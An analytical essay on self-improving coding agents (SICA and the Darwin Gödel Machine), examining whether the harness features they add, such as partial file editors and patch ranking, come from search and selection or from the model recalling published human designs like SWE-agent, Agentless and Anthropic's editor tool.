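# Why self-improving coding agents reinvent features of human-designed harnesses

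## Self-improving coding agents and the features they keep adding

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on software by reading and changing a project's files, running commands and acting on the results. A self-improving coding agent applies the same abilities to its own source code. People write the first version, called the seed agent, and test it on a set of programming problems. The agent then edits its own code, and they test the new version. In the spring of 2025, *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) presented SICA, and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presented DGM. Both systems raised their scores steeply, largely by adding features that human programmers had already built and published: editors that change part of a file, tools that find the relevant code, test runners, and procedures that produce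 several solutions and pick one.

The language model inside a self-improving coding agent only takes in and produces text. The rest of the agent is the harness, which many papers call a scaffold. It is ordinary code that sends the model its instructions, lists the available tools, executes the commands the model writes and returns the output for the next step. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey by Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), divides an agent into its assets (such as tools and memory), its architecture (the workflow and the organisation of any sub-agents) and the model's parameters. SICA and DGM don't change the model's parameters, so every improvement either system makes is a change to its own harness, in the broad sense that includes both assets and architecture. Because a harness is readable code, anyone can compare an agent's edit with a published human design.

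### Harnesses that people built

Most of the relevant human designs came out of work on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 Python projects on GitHub. The agent gets the text of an issue and the project's code, and must produce a patch (a set of changes to the files). Tests hidden from the agent check whether the patch works. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 of these problems. SWE-bench Verified is another subset, from which human reviewers removed problems that no agent could fairly be expected to solve.

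*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a harness from May 2024. Its designers had noticed that models working in a plain Linux shell struggled to edit small parts of a file and got no warning when an edit was invalid, so they built a small set of commands designed for models rather than people, which they called an agent-computer interface. A file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time. An edit command replaces a given range of lines, and a linter, a program that checks code for errors, rejects the edit if it breaks the syntax. Search commands look for file names or strings and return at most 50 matches.

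With OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench benchmark, where the best earlier system had solved 3.8%. On SWE-bench Lite it solved 18.0%, compared with 11.0% for the same model with only a shell. When Yang and colleagues removed parts one at a time, the Lite score fell to 10.3% without the edit command and to 12.7% with a viewer that displayed whole files. These human designers also worked partly by trial and feedback. They read through the agent's behaviour on development problems, proposed fixes, and swept over settings such as the window size.

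Agentless followed in July 2024, and Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, meant it as an objection to elaborate agents. The model in Agentless never chooses its next action. It fills in the steps of a fixed procedure:

1. The harness prints the project's folders and files as a tree, and the model names the files most likely to need a change. A text-similarity search adds further candidates.
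2. The model sees an outline of those files, with only the headers of classes and functions, and picks the ones to examine. It then sees their full code and narrows the choice down to the places to edit.
3. The model writes several candidate patches for those places.
4. The model also writes tests that try to reproduce the reported bug. The harness runs these together with the project's existing regression tests, which check that old functions still work, ranks the candidates by the results and submits the top one.

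Agentless solved 96 of the 300 Lite problems (32.00%) at 0.70 US dollars per problem, the highest score among open-source systems at the time. OpenAI adopted it to present the coding performance of its GPT-4o and o1 models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a paper on training reasoning models, still uses Agentless for its software-engineering tests, with a simplified search for the place to edit. *PatchPilot* (2025), which compares the harnesses of the period, reports that Agentless finds code, generates a patch and validates it, while SWE-agent lacks that last step.

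Agentless took its patch format from Aider, an open-source coding assistant by Paul Gauthier. Zhang and colleagues date Aider's publication to spring 2024. According to Xia and colleagues, Aider first analyses the code and builds a repository map, a summary of what the project contains and which parts call which, so that the model can tell which files need editing. The model then writes its change as a diff, which lists only the altered lines, and Aider runs regression tests to check whether the change is plausible. Gauthier also maintains a benchmark called Polyglot, with tasks in C++, Rust, Python and other languages, most of which require a solution in a single file.

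### The loop of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the rewrite is beneficial. Such proofs are infeasible for real software, so Zhang and colleagues used benchmark tests instead. They deliberately kept the seed agent sparse. It had one tool for running shell commands and one for viewing, creating and overwriting files, and the second could only display or replace whole files. Later versions were stored in an archive that initially held only the seed.

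Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. The choice is random, but the odds depend on α, the share of benchmark tasks that an agent has solved, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent's weight in the draw is

w = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 (α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The left-hand factor rises with an agent's score, and the right-hand one falls as the agent has more working children. Among agents with no children, one that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5 and one that scores 20% has a weight of about 0.05. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight also drops to 0.05, so a weak agent can become a parent late in the run.

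The next step is the proposal, an untested change to the harness. According to the paper's appendix, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, makes the diagnosis, although the body of the paper describes the parent as analysing its own logs. o1 receives a summary of the agent, the agent's code, the log of a task the agent failed, the failed patch, and the hidden tests with their results. It is prompted to list possible improvements to the agent's general coding ability, choose one with high impact, and write it up as a GitHub issue. The parent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), then implements the change in its own code to produce the child.

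DGM then tests the child on 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code, and afterwards on 50 more. On SWE-bench, a child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive is tested on additional tasks, for a total of 200. Any child that compiles and can still edit a codebase enters the archive, whatever its score. Selection, the use of benchmark scores to decide which agents to keep or build upon, works in DGM by affecting an agent's odds of becoming a parent. Self-modification cannot alter the archive or the rule for choosing parents.

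Zhang and colleagues ran 80 iterations on each benchmark. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) both edited the harness and solved the tasks, and the score on 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 20.0% for the seed to 50.0% for the best agent. OpenHands, a human-built open-source agent, solved 51.0% of the same tasks with the same model. In the Polyglot run, Claude edited the harness and OpenAI's o3-mini solved the tasks. The best agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search and 30.7% on the full benchmark, where the seed scored 14.2%. A drop like this is expected when the best agent is selected and scored on the same tasks, and the SWE-bench result was never checked on the full benchmark. Control runs without the archive, or with the seed making all the edits, ended with lower scores.

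### The loop of the Self-Improving Coding Agent

Robeyns and colleagues started from a much fuller harness. Their seed agent could open and close files, run shell commands, use a calculator, and hand work to three sub-agents, one each for coding, problem-solving and reasoning. An overseer, a separate model call that ran every 30 seconds by default, checked for loops and could cancel a stuck agent. But the only purpose-built tool for changing files was again one that overwrote them entirely.

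SICA runs the current agent on all the benchmarks and stores the results in an archive. The best version so far, rather than one drawn at random, then looks through the archive, chooses an improvement and implements it to produce the next agent. In one run that the paper traces, a sub-agent compared earlier versions, looked at their best and worst problems, consulted the reasoning agent and recommended a feature. A second sub-agent wrote and debugged the code, and a third tested it independently. SICA's agent therefore proposes its own changes, whereas DGM gets proposals from a separate model.

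"Best" means highest utility. If S is the benchmark score between 0 and 1, C the cost in dollars and T the time in seconds, the utility of an agent is

U = 0.5 S + 0.25 (1 − min(1, C/10)) + 0.25 (1 − min(1, T/300))

and a run that hits the time limit of 300 seconds loses half of its utility. An agent that solves a problem for 2 dollars in 120 seconds earns 0.5 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.85. One that fails at the same cost and speed still earns 0.35. Half of the weight lies on thrift and speed, with the consequence that a cut of 60 seconds in running time is worth as much as ten percentage points of benchmark score.

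The run lasted 15 iterations and cost about $7,000. Most of the agent ran on Sonnet 3.5 (v2), the same Claude model that DGM lists under another name, while the reasoning sub-agent used o3-mini. The score on a fixed random set of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 17% to 53%. The benchmarks also included competitive-programming questions and two custom tests of file editing and code navigation.

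The scores rose unevenly, and some of the rise had little to do with the quality of the new features. Robeyns and colleagues point out that the five-minute limit probably held the early scores down, and that much of the initial gain came from faster file editing and lower cost. Chance matters too, since with 50 tasks a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points. The score jumped from 22% to 38% at iteration 4, where the only change the paper lists is that some tests were simplified for easier maintenance. It fell from 44% to 27% at iteration 13 and recovered to 53% one iteration later. The scores are convincing evidence of an upward trend over the whole run, but much weaker evidence for the effect of any single feature.

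All of these SWE-bench scores are now outdated. OpenAI published the Verified subset in 2024 but said in February 2026 that it no longer usefully measured coding ability. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. It had also found signs that leading models had been trained on some of the benchmark's problems. In September 2026 the research institute Epoch AI, on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, rated the benchmark as flawed. The absolute scores therefore mean very little, but gains within a run still mean something because the bad tests affect a seed agent and its descendants alike.

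### The features that recur

Sakana AI, which developed DGM with the University of British Columbia, lists the system's additions in its article *The Darwin Gödel Machine*: a patch validation step, better file viewing, enhanced editing tools, the generation and ranking of several solutions, and a history of earlier attempts. The code changes that Zhang and colleagues print for the best SWE-bench agent show the order in which it gained its features. The first was a check that made the agent try again if its patch was empty or changed only test files. The agent then gained the ability to view a range of lines, and after that to replace a single piece of text in a file. The next change added a routine that summarises the conversation when it exceeds the model's input limit. The agent then began to produce up to three candidate patches and choose among them using regression tests. The last change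 gave each new attempt the earlier patches and their test results.

The best Polyglot agent started separately but developed in a similar way. It gained a test runner, up to three attempts per task with a report on earlier attempts, and an editor that could replace text, insert lines and undo changes. Later edits made the test reports more detailed.

SICA's additions were narrower. Robeyns and colleagues list 14 changes, at least eight of which concern file editing, beginning with a "Smart Editor" at iteration 1. Four more concern finding or summarising code. The most notable, at iteration 9, uses the abstract syntax tree, a representation of a program's grammatical structure, to find where a name is defined.

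| Feature | Earliest of the human harnesses described above | Self-improving system that added it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial editor | Aider (diffs) and SWE-agent (line ranges), both spring 2024 | DGM, in both runs; SICA |
| Code locator | Aider (repository map) and SWE-agent (search commands), both spring 2024 | SICA |
| Test runner | Aider, spring 2024 | DGM, in the Polyglot run |
| Patch ranking | Agentless, July 2024 | DGM, in both runs |
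| Memory of past attempts | | DGM, in both runs |

Older harnesses may have had the same features, so the dates in the table are the latest possible ones. Xia and colleagues credit earlier program-repair tools with the idea of sampling many patches. They also describe AutoCodeRover, another 2024 system, which let a model search for a method within a given class. This is closer to SICA's locator than either harness in the table. Memory of past attempts also predates DGM, despite the empty cell. Reflexion, a general method for language-model agents that Shinn and colleagues published in 2023, fed reflections on earlier attempts into later ones.

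Only the partial editor appears in all three runs, two of DGM and one of SICA. Patch ranking and memory of past attempts appear in both DGM runs, which shared a method and a proposing model, but not in SICA's list. Only SICA's list includes the locator. The editor was not invented fully independently each time, because the same Claude model wrote the code in all three runs. The printed changes for DGM cover only the ancestors of the best agents, so other agents in each archive may have other features.

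DGM assembled some of its additions partly from code that humans had already written. In the SWE-bench run, the first file it changed already imported a function named `score_tie_breaker` and contained routines for running regression tests. A descendant later ranked patches by calling that function and those routines. In the Polyglot run, the seed held a table of test commands for each programming language, and the new test runner executes the commands in that table.

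### Where a proposal came from and why it was kept

The question why an agent added a partial editor contains two questions, and Zhou and colleagues separate them in their formal description of self-evolving agents. They write A for the current agent, τ for the record of its actions and f for the feedback it received. An update mechanism U turns these into a candidate:

Ã = U(A, τ, f)

A separate rule then decides whether the candidate Ã replaces A or is discarded. The model's training, the logs it read and the instructions in the prompt shape the candidate, while the candidate's survival depends on how the changed agent performed and how the loop uses performance to produce further descendants.

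Benchmark scores can help explain why a feature survived, but they don't show whether the model recalled or discovered it. Suppose o1 proposed a line-range editor. It could have recalled the idea from a description of SWE-agent in its training data, or discovered it through failed attempts and their feedback, when it would not have produced it from training alone. The editor and the gain in score would be the same either way. Even proof of recall would not explain why this proposal succeeded when so many others failed. In DGM's SWE-bench run, only 51.3% of the children could still edit code.

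"Kept" also means something different in each system. DGM keeps a child in its archive even if it scores poorly, and that child may have successful descendants. In the SWE-bench run, the best agent's ancestors included versions from iterations 4 and 56 that scored below their parents. SICA builds on whichever version has the highest utility, so a feature can be kept because it saves time or money, or because the version containing it scored well by chance.

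Familiar features may return because the loop of trial and selection finds what works, because the model recalls published harnesses, or because the task and the experimental set-up leave few alternatives. More than one of these explanations can be true, and a single edit could support all three. For example, an agent that can only overwrite whole files will fail in ways that show up in its logs. A model trained on text about line-range editing can readily propose it as a fix, and the version that adopts it will score higher on a benchmark full of long files.

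## The view that search finds what works

If search explains the recurrence, agents keep adding partial editors because partial editors help, and any process that tries many changes and builds on the successful ones will eventually find them. Zhang and colleagues argue for DGM along these lines. They compare it to biological evolution, in which mutations arise unchecked and natural selection sorts them afterwards, and they doubt that anyone could choose the right features by reasoning alone. In their view, even the effect of a tool that seems certain to help, such as a search tool or a test runner, depends on the model's training and on the task. A testing tool that works well in one set-up may confuse the agent in another.

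They also expect weak agents to be useful, because a version that scores badly may contain part of a good design. For this reason, they call the agents in the archive stepping stones. Sakana AI reports that some low-scoring ancestors, which a simpler search might have discarded, contributed to large gains in their descendants. Because editing a harness is a coding task, an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself.

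### How a weak agent becomes a parent

DGM's rule for choosing parents lets weak agents become parents. A childless agent scoring 20% is only about a tenth as likely to be drawn as a childless one scoring 50%, but an archive soon holds many weak agents. Suppose it contains one childless agent at 50%, with a weight of 0.5, and ten at 20%, each with a weight of 0.047. The ten have a combined weight of 0.47, so one of them becomes the parent in almost half of all draws.

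Early in a run, when every score is low, a strong agent also loses its lead after only a few working children. An agent that scores 30% starts with a weight of 0.12, but after two working children its weight falls to 0.04, below the weight of a childless agent that scores 20%.

Each child in DGM has a single parent, so two good features that arise on separate branches can't merge. One branch can gain the other's feature only through a fresh proposal, which makes some repetition likely within any archive. Later systems combine branches or choose parents differently. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents combine material from different branches, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine rates a parent by its own performance and that of its descendants, while DGM's rule ignores the descendants. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* itself chooses parents by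 ranking agents through pairwise comparisons.

DGM's best SWE-bench agent descends from two versions that scored below their parents, and Zhang and colleagues cite these dips as evidence that keeping weak agents helps. The evidence is weak because DGM doesn't repeat its tests, and even an unchanged agent's score would vary from one test to the next. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) estimates from DGM's public logs that chance alone could give the measured change from parent to child a standard deviation of up to 3.3 percentage points. An agent that scored slightly below its parent may therefore be no worse than its parent.

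### The control runs

Better evidence comes from control runs in which Zhang and colleagues changed one part of DGM at a time. The table shows how the best agent from each run scored on the tasks used during the search.

| Version of DGM | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Seed agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: each working child replaces its parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Fixed editor: the seed makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
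| Greedy choice: the best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The control without an archive also removes selection by benchmark score. A new version replaces its parent whenever it can still edit code, even if it scores lower. The control gained three points on SWE-bench and none on Polyglot. By one calculation, which makes plausible assumptions about noise, the average edit in the SWE-bench run added at most about half a point.

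The greedy control restores selection but, much as SICA does, builds only on the best version so far. It achieved about two thirds of DGM's gain on each benchmark, so most of the improvement did not require branching from other agents. The chance to do so may have added the remaining third.

Selection could have produced the whole rise in scores even if the edits had no effect on average. In He's analysis of DGM's SWE-bench run, a child scored 1.1 points higher than its parent on average, with a standard deviation of 7.2 points. A typical edit fixed about seven of 58 tasks and broke about six. A simulation by He applied DGM's own rules for choosing parents and admitting children to edits whose true effects varied widely but averaged zero. The best simulated agent had a median score of 51%, compared with 50% for the best real agent. The simulated and real scores were 44% and 39% for the run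 with a fixed editor, and 24% and 23% for the run without an archive. The simulation took its noise and its spread of effects from the same runs it was meant to reproduce, so the match shows that selection was sufficient, but not whether anything else contributed.

The simulation also shows roughly how much luck can affect a single run. Nine in ten simulated runs of the full DGM ended between 37% and 65%, a range that includes the real scores of the greedy and fixed-editor controls. Zhang and colleagues report only one SWE-bench run of each kind, so DGM's lead over those two controls on that benchmark could be due to chance. The run without an archive scored 23.0%, far below the range.

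Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot, with a mean score of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If the Polyglot controls vary as little, chance is unlikely to explain their lower scores of 28% and 30%. The repeat runs are good evidence that the search reliably reaches similar scores, but Zhang and colleagues report only the scores, so the runs don't show whether it arrives at the same features each time.

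Even a real advantage over the fixed editor would not show that DGM's agents had learned to make better changes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the advantage to self-improvement, but He found no sign in the SWE-bench run that higher-scoring parents made better edits. The full DGM did produce more edits that worked at all. In that run, 51.3% of the children could still edit code, compared with 32.5% under the fixed editor. Over 80 iterations that makes about 41 working agents instead of 26, and the best of 41 will tend to beat the best of 26 even if the edits are equally good. Breaking itself less often is a useful improvement in an agent, but it gives the search more candidates, not better ideas. The full run also cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 for either the fixed-editor or the no-archive run, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test the controls with the same budget.

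### One idea, two editors

Selection only helps if changes differ in value, and an appendix to the DGM paper describes two versions of the same idea that performed very differently. In the SWE-bench run, agents 6 and 24 both came from proposals for finer-grained file editing. Agent 6 kept the old command for overwriting a file and added two modes to it, one for changing numbered lines and one for replacing a given piece of text. Agent 24 dropped the old command for one that replaces a piece of text if it occurs exactly once in the file and otherwise returns an error. Agent 6 scored 23.3%, while agent 24 scored 40.5% and became an ancestor of many later agents.

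The code that Zhang and colleagues print for agent 6 suggests some reasons for its low score. Its text-replacement mode changes every occurrence of the given text, even when only one should change. The editor also cancels an edit if the file's first three or last three lines differ too much from what they were before. Inserting a single line at the top of a file, such as a library import, can trigger this check.

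The case for search is strongest here. A model may know that coding agents benefit from partial editors and still write one that blocks ordinary edits. A few dozen benchmark tasks can reveal a fault like this that general knowledge of the feature doesn't. DGM can also try several versions of a feature and build on the one that works, so even a recalled idea may reach its useful form through trial and feedback.

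The two scores overstate the case a little. Agent 24 built on an editor that could already display a range of lines, while agent 6 started from the seed's editor. The scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 23.3% is 14 out of 60 and 40.5% is 81 out of 200. Zhang and colleagues add that the two agents received very different suggestions, but they appear to have printed the suggestions under the wrong headings, with the request to replace a unique piece of text under agent 6 and the request for line and token editing under agent 24.

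### Transfer to other models and benchmarks

If the search had only fitted a harness to one model and a few dozen tasks, the gains should disappear elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents with other models and on each other's benchmark, and compared them with the seed agent under the same conditions.

| Agent evolved on | Tested on | Model | Seed | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
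| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | o3-mini | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

The agent from the SWE-bench run transferred well. In the seed harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than the older model used in that run, but it reached 59.5% in the evolved harness. On Polyglot, the SWE-bench agent scored 28.9%, close to the 30.7% of the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. It seems that a search on quite different tasks can find most of what helps on Polyglot.

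The agent from the Polyglot run is a weaker case. It had more than doubled o3-mini's score on the full benchmark, but it raised the two Claude models' scores by only 1.3 and 1.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Its gain on SWE-bench, nine tasks if the test set was the usual 200, could also be chance. The Claude models already scored above 30% on Polyglot in the seed harness. Perhaps they were already running tests through the shell and correcting their own mistakes without being told to, and the evolved harness mainly made up for o3-mini's failure to do so. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models. The evidence for transfer between programming languages seems stronger. When they evolved an agent only on Polyglot's Python tasks, it did about as well in the other languages as an agent evolved on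 all the languages.

Transfer is good evidence that many of the features are useful in general. It doesn't show whether the agent discovered them or recalled them, because an editor copied from SWE-agent would transfer just as well.

### Selection and the supply of ideas

The control runs can't separate discovery from recall either. But a search can only select from what the model proposes, and a little arithmetic shows how narrow the supply is. Suppose that a model proposes a certain feature with probability p each time it is asked, and that the tries are independent. The chance that the feature comes up at least once in 80 tries, the length of a DGM run, is

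1 − (1 − p)^80

If the model suggests a feature with probability p in each iteration, the chance that it appears at least once in 80 iterations is 98% for p = 0.05, 55% for p = 0.01, and only 8% for p = 0.001. For p = 0.001, a 50% chance would take 693 iterations, which would cost around $190,000 at the price of DGM's SWE-bench run, about $275 per iteration. The feature must also end up in a working agent. If about half of the children fail, as in that run, the chances over 80 iterations fall to 87% for p = 0.05 and 4% for p = 0.001. A feature that appears within 80 iterations, and again in the next run, is therefore probably one that the model suggests fairly often.

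There is direct evidence of this for the partial editor. Early in DGM's SWE-bench run, He reports, three different failures in two software projects led to the same proposal for two different parents. The proposal was to let the editor change a range of lines instead of rewriting whole files.

He also tested whether edits tend to repair the failures that prompted them. When DGM starts from a failed task, it picks the task at random, so if edits had no such tendency, the chosen task should fare no better than the parent's other failures. Out of 145 edits in six runs, 12 repaired the chosen task, compared with about 16 expected by chance. The test would very probably have detected an advantage of ten percentage points, but it can't detect a change that helps with every failure equally, such as a better editor. DGM instructs o1 to propose general changes of this kind, rather than ones specific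 to the task. Still, the finding counts against the idea that DGM advances by learning something particular from each failure.

The value of p also depends on people. In some iterations, DGM starts from a goal that its designers wrote, such as avoiding empty patches, which presumably makes a matching feature much more likely. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) measured a similar effect in ShinkaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs. On the problem of packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve matched its published result in all three runs with a prompt full of expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt.

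Gideoni and colleagues then compared ShinkaEvolve with a simple search that samples many programs independently from a model, tests them all and keeps the best. On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. A variant that shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of their scores, did so on six.

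Gideoni and colleagues also applied both methods to the design of harnesses for competition mathematics. Independent sampling seemed to do better at first, but the two methods came out level when they tested the chosen harnesses ten times instead of three. Both did worse than a simple handwritten majority vote. The searches had picked harnesses whose high scores were partly due to luck, and DGM faces the same risk because it also selects on noisy scores. These harnesses were short programs for answering questions, far simpler than a coding agent's codebase, so the results may not fully apply to DGM. But they are a reason to ask whether a feature found by an elaborate search would also have appeared in 80 separate requests to the same model.

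### Whether earlier designs improve later ones

One reply is that DGM's tries aren't independent. Each proposal modifies the parent's current code, so p changes as designs accumulate. A feature that would make little sense for the seed may be an obvious next step for a descendant. For example, the best SWE-bench agent's memory of earlier patches made sense only because the agent had already begun to produce several.

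Keeping each successful step makes a long combination far more likely, even if every step has the same modest probability. The best SWE-bench agent had six additions. Suppose each had a probability of 0.05 on any try and they had to come in a fixed order. A single proposal would contain all six with probability 0.05⁶, so about one in 800,000 series of 80 independent tries would produce such a proposal. If the loop keeps each successful step and always builds on the latest, it needs only six successes anywhere in the 80 tries, which has a probability of 21%. DGM spreads its tries over many parents, so its real odds for any one sequence are lower, but this kind of search can assemble a harness that the model would almost never write in one go. The combination could then be a discovery even if the model recalled every part of it. However, Agentless had already combined several of the same parts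 in 2024.

The reply can explain new features only if earlier designs also make good new ideas more likely. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025) tested this in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, using Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), an earlier method by three of DGM's authors. In ADAS, a model called the meta-agent, here OpenAI's GPT-4o, writes complete agents as programs. These agents called the older GPT-3.5 to answer questions from four benchmarks covering reading comprehension, mathematics in several languages, general knowledge and graduate-level science. Every run started with seven human-designed agents, including majority voting and a debate between copies of a model, and lasted 30 iterations. The three versions of the experiment differed only in which earlier designs GPT-4o received before writing the next one. The scores below are averages over the four benchmarks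 and three runs.

| Designs shown to GPT-4o | Best agent on the questions used in the search | Same agent on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| All designs so far | 55.0 | 52.2 |
| Only the seven human designs | 60.0 | 55.9 |
| The seven best designs so far | 60.3 | 55.2 |

The best of the human designs scored 49.0 on the new questions, so the search found better agents. But it found worse ones when GPT-4o saw all its earlier designs than when it saw none. El and colleagues conclude that earlier designs help if the meta-agent sees only the best. Their figures support this for the questions used in the search, where the average of the top 15 agents rose from 51.2 to 53.1. On new questions, the advantage of the best agent disappeared. With three runs per version, a difference of 0.7 points in either direction means little, and the safest reading is that a selected archive was about as good as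 no archive.

The experiment is a fair test of whether a model gets better ideas from looking at its earlier work, but a poor test of accumulation in DGM. GPT-4o wrote each new agent as a fresh program and had to pick out what was useful from the examples in its prompt, whereas a DGM child starts as a copy of its parent's code and keeps every feature that the edit doesn't change. The scores reflect this inheritance. He found that a ten-point gap between two parents corresponded, on average, to a gap of about 6.5 points between their children. The ADAS runs were also short. GPT-4o saw human designs even when its own were hidden, so El and colleagues never measured what a model proposes without any examples.

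DGM's logs provide little support for the stronger claim either. If accumulated designs led to better ideas, editing a strong agent should add more than editing a weak one. In the SWE-bench run, He found a slope of −0.15 between a parent's score and the gain from editing it, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.35 to +0.02, so edits to stronger agents were, if anything, slightly less productive. A strong agent has fewer failures left to repair and more successes to lose, which could hide some improvement in the proposed edits. But there is no sign of such an improvement, and inherited code is enough to explain how DGM's features built up.

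## The view that the model recalls published harnesses

If DGM's stronger agents don't receive better proposals, the good ideas must come from somewhere else, and the obvious candidate is the language model's training. A model that writes code has learned from a vast amount of public code and text about code, some of which describes coding agents and what makes them work. On the recall view, a model suggests a partial editor because it has learned the standard solution, just as it has for a sorting routine. Testing and selection then only determine which recalled ideas stay.

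This view would explain why separate runs converge, since the models behind them learned from much the same text. SICA gained its Smart Editor at the first iteration because the model could suggest it without learning anything from the run. Three different failures in DGM led to the same proposal, as He found, because each called for a fix the model already knew. On this view, recalled features also tend to help, and to transfer to other models, because the people who published them had already done most of the search and thrown out the versions that didn't work.

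Zhang and colleagues describe DGM's features as discoveries, but they accept some premises of the recall view. They expect SWE-bench to be in the training data of current models, which is one reason they also used Polyglot, a less widely known benchmark. They also acknowledge that the underlying model's abilities limit what DGM can do. Both remarks concern the model's general knowledge and skill rather than harness designs.

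The recall view is almost certainly true in a weak sense. For decades, programmers have used editors that replace a piece of text, and the idea appears in the training data of any model trained on code. A stronger version, that the model recalls a particular harness, predicts that an agent's additions will resemble that harness more closely than the task requires.

### Arbitrary details as evidence

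Two editing tools may both replace single pieces of text because that is a good way for a model to change a file, so this resemblance is weak evidence that one design came from the other. Shared names and conventions are better evidence. An editing tool works equally well whether a programmer calls the text to be replaced `old_str`, `search` or `before`, so the task gives two programmers no reason to choose the same word.

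Scholars who trace how manuscripts were copied from one another rely on the same principle. If two copies share a meaningless error, they very probably descend from an earlier copy that contained it, since separate scribes rarely make the same error by accident. A shared correct reading is weaker evidence of such a copy, because each may have it from the original.

A likelihood ratio expresses the strength of such evidence:

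LR = P(shared details | common source) / P(shared details | no common source)

This ratio multiplies the odds that someone gave to a common source before looking at the details. For a useful function, both probabilities are high and the ratio is close to 1. For an arbitrary name, the lower probability may be small and the ratio large. A high ratio supports a common source, but that source could be the model's training or something the model read during the run.

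### DGM's editor beside Anthropic's

DGM's published code changes allow this test because a very similar editor already existed. Anthropic released a text editor tool with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, according to the change log in its documentation. The tool has five commands, and developers must write the code that carries them out. The table compares it with three versions of DGM's editor.

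| Anthropic's editor | DGM's seed | Best SWE-bench agent | Best Polyglot agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| `view` for a whole file or a directory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `view_range`, a pair of line numbers counted from 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −1 as the second number means the end of the file | No | Yes | No |
| `create` with `file_text` | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| `str_replace` with `old_str` and `new_str` | No | Yes | Yes |
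| Replacement only if `old_str` occurs exactly once | No | Yes | Yes |
| `insert` with `insert_line` and `new_str` | No | No | Yes |
| `insert_line` of 0 means the start of the file | No | No | No |
| `undo_edit` | No | No | Yes |

The seed also had a command called `edit`, which overwrote a whole file and has no counterpart in Anthropic's tool. The best SWE-bench agent dropped it, leaving three commands whose names all appear in Anthropic's tool. The best Polyglot agent kept `edit` and added the rest of Anthropic's set. Its editor takes the same seven parameters as Anthropic's (`command`, `path`, `file_text`, `view_range`, `old_str`, `new_str` and `insert_line`).

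One of these matches is especially hard to attribute to the task. Both editors use a parameter called `new_str` for the text of an `insert` command. That name makes sense beside `old_str`, but an insertion has no old text, so a programmer starting afresh would more naturally call the parameter `text` or `content`.

The Polyglot agent doesn't behave exactly like Anthropic's tool. Given the range from line 3 to −1, it returns everything from line 3 except the last line, because Python interprets −1 that way and the code makes no exception for it. Its first `insert` command placed new text before the given line, whereas Anthropic's places it after. A later edit changed the command to insert after the line, but it still rejects 0, so the agent can no longer insert text at the top of a file. These mismatches make it unlikely that the agent copied from the documentation. They are more consistent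 with a model that had learned the tool's names better than its rules.

Other programmers have given the same function different names. *Edit*, a web page that reproduces the instructions for the editing tool in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, has `file_path` where the DGM agents have `path`, and `old_string` where they have `old_str`. *Edit* also includes the rule that the old text must be unique in the file. Agent 6, the DGM agent from the same run with the poor partial editor, also descended from the seed and had Claude as its programmer, but its parameters included `edit_type`, `edit_actions`, `old_token` and `new_token`.

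A rough calculation gives an idea of the weight of the match. The Polyglot agent made at least five naming choices that the seed had not already settled: `view_range`, `str_replace`, the pair `old_str` and `new_str`, `insert_line`, and `undo_edit`. Suppose that a model with some access to Anthropic's design would reproduce each with probability 0.8, and that a model without it would hit on each with probability 0.3. If the choices are independent, the likelihood ratio is

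0.8⁵ / 0.3⁵ ≈ 135

Prior odds of 1 to 4 for a common source become about 34 to 1. But the result depends heavily on the second probability. If it is 0.6 instead of 0.3, the likelihood ratio falls to about 4.

For some of these names, a probability near 0.6 is more realistic than 0.3, which lowers the ratio. PHP has long had a `str_replace` function, and Python's replacement method takes an old and a new string, so `old_str` and `new_str` are natural names for a Python programmer. The choices also aren't fully independent, because a model that abbreviates "string" once will probably do so again. Anyone who looks for a match after the fact can also pick the most similar of many published editors. Even so, a common source is much more likely than coincidence to explain a match on all seven parameters, including `new_str` in its odd second role.

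### The seed was already a cut-down copy

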